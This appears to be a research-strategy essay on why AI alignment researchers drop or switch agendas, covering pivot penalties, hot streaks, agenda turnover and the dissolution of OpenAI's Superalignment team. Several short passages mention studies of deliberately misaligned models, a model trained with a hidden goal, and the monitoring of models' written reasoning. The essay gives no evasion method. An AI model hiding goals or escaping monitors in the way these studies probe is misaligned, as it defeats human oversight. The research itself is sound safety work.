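Citations are a doubtful measure of success when the aim is to solve an urgent problem. They reflect how much other researchers used or discussed a paper, which depends partly on how many people work on the subject. COVID-19 preprints received more citations than other preprints, but a citation count does not show whether a diagnostic model is useful. A monitoring tool that an AI company adopts may receive no citations.

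Average impact per paper can also mislead, because it gives little weight to a rare success. If a thousand scientists turn to a disease and one of them finds a treatment, the pivot was a great success for the public, even if the other 999 found nothing and hurt their careers.

Even if the penalty is as large as it appears, a scientist can have a good reason to accept it. Papers are 3.4 times as likely to be highly cited after the smallest pivots as after the largest (7.4 ÷ 2.2). If that ratio also held for useful results, a large pivot would be worthwhile whenever success on the new problem was more than 3.4 times as valuable as success on the old one. A chemist who thinks preventing an AI catastrophe is a hundred times as important as developing a better adhesive should probably accept the penalty.

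The case is much weaker for someone already working on alignment. Both agendas address the same danger, so one is less likely to be several times as valuable as the other. They are also usually closer together, which should reduce the penalty for switching. Moving from interpretability to monitoring may require learning only a few new methods, though moving from agent foundations to experiments on language models can mean learning almost everything again.

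Keeping the same topic can also harm a scientist's career when circumstances change. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examines US scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China before relations between the two countries worsened. Many of them changed topics, and those who did had lower citation impact. But those who kept their old topics had a larger fall in funding than comparable scientists without such ties. An alignment researcher whose funder abandons an agenda faces the same kind of choice, and changing agendas may be better than having to leave the field, even if their next few papers are worse.

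### Exploring before a hot streak

Research on hot streaks, periods when someone's work is much better than usual, suggests a way for researchers to combine exploring with commitment despite the pivot penalty.

In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied the publications of 20,040 scientists, along with the work of artists and film directors. Scientists' most-cited papers tended to come close together. About 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, and most of those had only one. A streak could start at any point in a career and most commonly lasted about 3.7 years, and scientists did not write more papers than usual during it. Nobel laureates averaged 1.7 streaks before the prize, and their streaks most commonly lasted about 5.2 years, according to *Scientific elite revisited* (2020).

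A later paper looked for what comes before a streak. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, grouped each scientist's papers into topics according to the references they shared. They then measured how widely the scientist's work was spread, using entropy:

**H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) ÷ log n**

Here n is the number of papers in the period and each p is the share of them on one topic. Ten papers on one topic give an H of 0, ten papers on ten topics give 1, and five papers on each of two topics give 0.3. Before a hot streak, H was higher than expected by chance, and during the streak it was lower. The chemist John Fenn's H fell from 0.55 to 0.25 when he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, a method of preparing large molecules for weighing, which won him a share of the 2002 Nobel prize in chemistry.

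When scientists explored and then concentrated their work, a hot streak was 19% more likely to begin than at a random time. Exploration alone and concentration alone each coincided with the start of a streak less often than chance would predict. After exploring, scientists were also less likely to settle on the topic they had tried most recently, or on the most cited or most popular one. This is weak evidence against alignment researchers moving to whatever has just become fashionable.

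The effect is modest, and the direction of cause is uncertain. Someone who finds a very good idea will concentrate on it, so the discovery could cause the commitment rather than result from it. The data also exclude people whose careers were too short to analyse, including those who explored, found nothing and left science.

These findings are compatible with the pivot penalty. When a scientist tries a new topic, the first paper counts as a large pivot and will probably do worse. If the topic turns out well, the rewards come in later papers, which count as small pivots because the scientist is no longer new to the topic. Hill and colleagues' method therefore attributes the penalty to changing topics and much of the benefit to staying. A scientist who keeps changing topics will incur the penalty repeatedly and get little of the benefit.

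### With three, ten or twenty years left

A researcher who is sure that only three years remain should expect little benefit from the kind of freedom the Howard Hughes institute offers, since its investigators had no clear advantage until the fourth or fifth year. Large pivots also look unpromising, because most of what the researcher could still publish would be early work in an unfamiliar subject. If a pivot is necessary, it should be to a nearby problem, preferably with collaborators who know it well. A typical hot streak would last longer than the time available, so any exploration has to take weeks instead of years.

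In a simplified version of the Howard Hughes results, greater freedom has no effect for four years and then doubles the rate at which someone produces outstanding work. Over ten years, that person would produce 60% more outstanding work. Ten years is also enough time to explore for a year or two, choose a direction, and stay with it for as long as a typical hot streak. A large pivot can be worthwhile if the researcher makes it early and does not make another soon afterwards.

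The same simplified calculation gives a gain of 80% with twenty years, only somewhat more than with ten. The extra decade helps more with recovering from mistakes, since a researcher could spend five years on an agenda that fails and still have time to learn another one properly. But most scientists have only one hot streak in their career, so having twenty years is no reason to plan on several.

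Someone who gives each of these dates an equal chance would expect freedom to add about 67% to total output on the same assumptions, because the longer careers contribute most of the work. Someone who planned only for the three-year case would see no value in that freedom. The gain is smaller if early work counts for more, or if results take several years to influence how companies build AI.

All these figures come from scientists who learned a new subject without today's AI systems. An AI agent that can summarise the literature, reproduce a standard experiment and point out a beginner's mistakes should shorten the learning period, and may reduce the pivot penalty. It could also let newcomers produce plausible but useless papers faster than they did in 2020.

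## How often alignment agendas are dropped, and for what reasons

A penalty for changing fields matters little to alignment if its researchers rarely change agendas. Nobody has tracked a large group of them from year to year, but there are two rough records of what the field has worked on: a list of events since 2005 and the annual reviews that Arb Research has published since 2023.

### Directions that merge and projects that vanish

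A genealogy of AI safety published in July 2026 lists 323 documented events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations, and links them to 129 actors and 18 research directions. Its compiler concludes that directions rarely die out. Most of those that seem to disappear have merged into other work or become less prominent.

Reward modelling is the clearest case of an agenda that ended because its results became widely used. Researchers train one model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions to train another. The genealogy has no event under that name after 2017, but the method became part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard way to train commercial chatbots. A keyword search for RLHF and related methods finds 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. An agenda that ends this way has matured,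 which is nearly the opposite of churn. The compiler wonders who will keep track of a method's failures once it counts as ordinary engineering.

Foundations and strategy, a group that includes agent foundations and broad philosophical work on global risks, had more events per year in 2024–2026 than in 2005–2013, even though its share of events fell from 67% to 6%. The share fell because the rest of the field grew much faster, so the drop is weaker evidence of abandonment than it looks. Leaving out grants, the genealogy has only nine events for the earlier period and 82 for the later one, so the percentages stand for about six events in nine years and about five in two and a half years.

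The genealogy also lists 31 foundings in the last period, against eight closures or changes of focus. Over the full two decades it lists 14 closures or changes of focus. Only three were closures: the FTX Future Fund, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI's Superalignment team. The other 11, including MIRI's, were changes of focus.

The compiler warns that these numbers include only the events the project collected, and that the project searched recent years in more detail. Closures are probably the easiest events to miss, because a new organisation announces itself, whereas a two-person project can stop without anyone writing about it.

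Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a better guide to small projects than the genealogy because it tracks about 70 agendas instead of events. The genealogy has only one event on agent foundations after 2021, but Arb lists ten outputs on the topic in the year to November 2025. It lists another ten on natural abstractions, the related idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts.

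The reviews measure turnover imperfectly because Arb Research redraws its categories every year. In the 2023 edition, Gavin complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that people did not know which agendas others had only renamed, which they had abandoned, or why. He also wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field.

Comparing the theory sections of the 2023 and 2025 editions gives a rough idea of how often agendas are dropped. Of 18 entries in 2023, about half have a recognisable successor among the 2025 headings. For example, two proposals for AI systems with provable safety guarantees now share one heading. Most of the entries without a successor had an estimated four people or fewer working on them in 2023. They include shard theory, which treats an agent as a collection of competing influences, and a one-person project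 on the boundaries between agents and their surroundings.

If half the entries ended in two years, the field lost about 30% of its theoretical projects a year, but that estimate is probably too high. Work on causal models of agents has no heading in 2025, but Arb still lists a group at Google DeepMind that studies them. Alex Turner, one of the people behind shard theory, also appears in 2025 under newer topics and may have carried some of its ideas into them.

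These records suggest that small theoretical projects often disappear, while large directions rarely do. Even a well-known pivot may not change what most people work on. In the year that Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized sparse autoencoders, Arb found 44 outputs on that family of methods and three on the team's new pragmatic approach.

### A four-year plan that lasted ten months

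The most prominent alignment agenda to end early was that of OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose whole plan was shaped by a deadline. *Introducing Superalignment* announced the team on 5 July 2023, under the leadership of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem.

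Leike explained the four-year deadline in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023). He wanted a goal that was ambitious but felt achievable, and results that would still be useful if AI advanced very quickly. Four years left little time for people to develop a full theory of how to align something far more intelligent than they are. Leike thought a real solution would look quite different from existing methods and might include formal proofs, but he didn't know what it would be.

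The team therefore chose a nearer target, an AI system of roughly human ability that people could trust to do alignment research. More computing power would then provide more researchers. Leike thought AI would have to take over more than 99% of the tasks to multiply human researchers' output by a hundred or more.

He worked backwards from the deadline. The automated researcher should be mostly finished by mid-2026. By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques would make it trustworthy, so that nearly everything left was engineering. That gave them two years for the research itself, which had three parts:

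- Use AI to help people supervise tasks they cannot judge alone, and study how a model behaves on tasks that nobody has supervised.
- Automate the search for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
- Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and check that the team's methods catch them.

The plan allowed for the forecast to be wrong. If capable models came late, the team would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If superintelligence seemed likely to arrive sooner, the team would adapt. Leike said that if the team missed the goal for other reasons, it would have to tell the public and might need to pivot.

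OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, more than a year before the first of these milestones. Sutskever had just left the company, and Leike resigned within days. According to Fortune (2024), Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Much of the disagreement was over computing power. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) cited about six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to its 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

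Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever did not come back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

The agenda was designed around a deadline, and it ended because the company would not give it the resources and its leaders left, not because an experiment failed or timelines changed. The team had published one of its main results, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, in December 2023. A few months before that, Leike had told Filan that he was becoming more optimistic about the problem.

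Commercial competition probably contributed too. A company racing to release products has a reason to keep its chips for them, whatever its leaders believe about superintelligence. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn describes their plan as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theoretical work on future ones. The plan favours quicker work, but competition explains that preference at least as well as short timelines do.

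### Where the work went

OpenAI reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it would integrate their work more deeply with its other research, a change that had begun weeks earlier. Many later left the company. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight other safety researchers who had left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

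At the end of 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to the team at OpenAI and no public alignment agenda there. The team's work continued elsewhere. Leike was leading Anthropic's Scalable Alignment team, and Google DeepMind had engineers working on automated alignment research. Arb lists four outputs that year on supervising strong models with weaker ones, six on debate between AI systems to help human judges, and five on using AI to explain the internals of other AI systems. Anthropic also tried a version of the third part of the plan in 2025 by hiding a goal in a model to see whether investigators could find it.

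Those numbers are modest for an approach that had been central. Gavin wrote in 2023 that the big laboratories seemed to be "betting the farm" on scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI. But researchers did not abandon the aim. The agents described in August 2026, which beat experienced safety researchers at reducing seven alignment failures, did part of the job Leike had wanted an automated researcher to do, and they arrived within weeks of his target date. But they worked only on problems with a clear test, and nobody had yet used such a system to align a superintelligence.

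OpenAI's decision harmed the programme's overall plan more than its individual lines of work. Other people understood those lines well enough to continue them, but the surviving projects no longer shared a budget, a schedule or anyone responsible for fitting them together.

In an earlier reorganisation, OpenAI moved one agenda out of its alignment team because it wanted much more of that work. Leike's previous alignment team had two halves, one for current models and one for problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT became a large product, the first half's work moved to many other teams and grew to occupy more than a hundred people. The second half became Superalignment, which later ended because the company wanted less of its work.

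### Rival explanations for churn

Urgency has at least five competitors as an explanation for why researchers leave an agenda. Each predicts a different pattern of departures:

| Cause | Example | Pattern that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | The call to drop work that cannot pay off within a year | People leave slow agendas soon after their own forecasts move earlier |
| Failed results | MIRI's unpublished research | People leave after a disappointing test, whatever their timelines |
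| Lost funding | The FTX collapse | One funder's grantees leave, while others on the same agenda stay |
| Hiring by AI companies | Safety researchers moving to Anthropic | Work stops when its leader takes a job, even if it was going well |
| New models | Emergent misalignment | People move after a release, to questions the new model raised |
| Fashion | Mechanistic interpretability | People move to whatever is popular, whether it is quick or slow |

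The FTX collapse is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how losing funding affects research agendas, because it was unrelated to the merits of the research. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, made $18.7 million of named grants to AI safety between February and August 2022. The exchange failed in November, and some recipients had to return money. Redwood Research had been promised or paid $6.6 million of the total, but it also received $10.7 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest donor. By 2023 Redwood had developed its agenda on AI control. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor, more than doubled its annual giving in 2023, to $42.3 million.

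The genealogy lists no research organisation that closed in 2022 or 2023, so the loss of FTX funding does not seem to have ended any large research direction. It may have ended small projects that had only one grant. Comparing FTX's grantees with similar researchers who had other funders would show how many projects ended for this reason and provide a useful benchmark for the effect of urgency.

Grants cannot explain the growth of interpretability. The genealogy could trace only about $1 million in grants to interpretability, although its keyword search found 657 papers from 2025 alone. AI companies presumably pay many of the researchers directly. The April 2026 assessment that found ambitious technical research disappointing also judged that Anthropic had come to employ most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. Commenters pointed out that many other organisations exist, but nobody produced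 a count. One commenter gave a good reason for Anthropic's appeal, which is that many of the most worrying behaviours do not appear in small models, so outsiders have trouble studying them.

Hiring changes research agendas even when nobody objects to them. Another post from the same month describes how companies might draw safety researchers into work on current products. That work is interesting and becomes more important as models improve, so each researcher has a good reason to take it. But fewer people could then be working on theory just as AI approaches a critical threshold.

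The arrival of new models is the strongest alternative to urgency as an explanation for the turnover. The 2023 review listed supervising a model through its written reasoning as a small project at Anthropic, with two named researchers. By 2025, when reasoning models had become common, Arb Research listed 17 outputs on it from people at many organisations. According to Gavin, agendas also turned over completely between about 2018 and 2023, when forecasts of AI within a year or two were much rarer, so turnover on that scale can happen without very short timelines.

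Fashion is harder to identify, because a popular topic may deserve its popularity. In 2023 Gavin thought, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability probably had its share of people already. The number of papers on the topic that the genealogy's search found then rose fivefold in two years. Researchers may have been herding, or they may have been right to see more opportunities than he did. AI tools may be a new cause of herding. If everyone uses the same few assistants, topics the assistants handle badly will feel slow to work on, and researchers may abandon those topics at the same time.

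### Telling urgency apart from the rest

Several of these causes are hard to separate from short timelines. A funder who expects AI within three years may stop paying for slow work, and a researcher with the same forecast may join a company to be closer to the decisions. Lost funding or a new job would then look like the reason the agenda was dropped, although short timelines led to both. New models also make the causes hard to separate, because they raise new questions and shorten forecasts at the same time.

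A good study would ask researchers every year for their forecasts, agenda, funding and employer, then compare people on the same agenda whose forecasts had changed by different amounts. Suppose 100 researchers moved their median forecast at least two years earlier and 100 did not. If 30 of the first group and 20 of the second leave the agenda, shortened timelines account for about 10 of the 50 departures, provided the groups are otherwise alike. Without the second group, someone might attribute all 30 departures in the first to shortened timelines.

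Forecasts that move later are especially useful for testing whether urgency or new models drive researchers out of slow agendas. Some prominent forecasters pushed their dates back in 2025 while new models kept appearing. Researchers who adopted the later dates should have left slow agendas less often that year if urgency was the cause, but about as often as before if new models were.

Researchers could supply better evidence by publishing a short note whenever they drop an agenda. The 2023 review lists a postmortem for one small theory project, but such documents are rare. In the note, researchers could report on any test they had planned and say whether they would have continued with ten more years or another grant.

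### Paying for variety in advance

People who leave tend to go to the same places, whatever causes them to leave. As a remedy, the April 2026 post about work on current products proposes that funders and organisations spend a meaningful share of their resources, though not a majority, on a wide range of ideas, so that the field can change course quickly. The situation could change drastically even if it doesn't look ready to, as it did after 2019.

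The case for keeping a few people on neglected agendas is stronger when time is short, because rebuilding an agenda takes up more of the time remaining. Suppose the field has three years left when researchers discover that they need a theory the field has dropped. If newcomers take 18 months to learn it from old papers, half the time is gone. A team of three who had kept working on it might train them in six months. Ten such teams, each on a different agenda, would cost 30 salaries. If each agenda had an independent 10% chance of becoming essential, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

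Those probabilities are invented, and a funder with money for 30 salaries could instead spend it all on the most promising quick project. The proposal gives no method for choosing the ideas or deciding when to stop funding one. It suggests looking for research that AI systems do badly, since human neglect would do the most harm there. A list of such research would need frequent revision, because AI quickly went from failing at research mathematics to solving famous problems.

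Founding more organisations does not guarantee a variety of agendas. The genealogy lists 24 foundings in 2024, more than in any other year, but many of the new groups had one to five people and worked on interpretability, AI security or the monitoring of written reasoning. A varied portfolio also would not last if every group felt free to change its agenda in response to the news. Teams on unfashionable agendas have to keep working on them, with funding for several years, so that others can join them and the field can pivot quickly if circumstances change.
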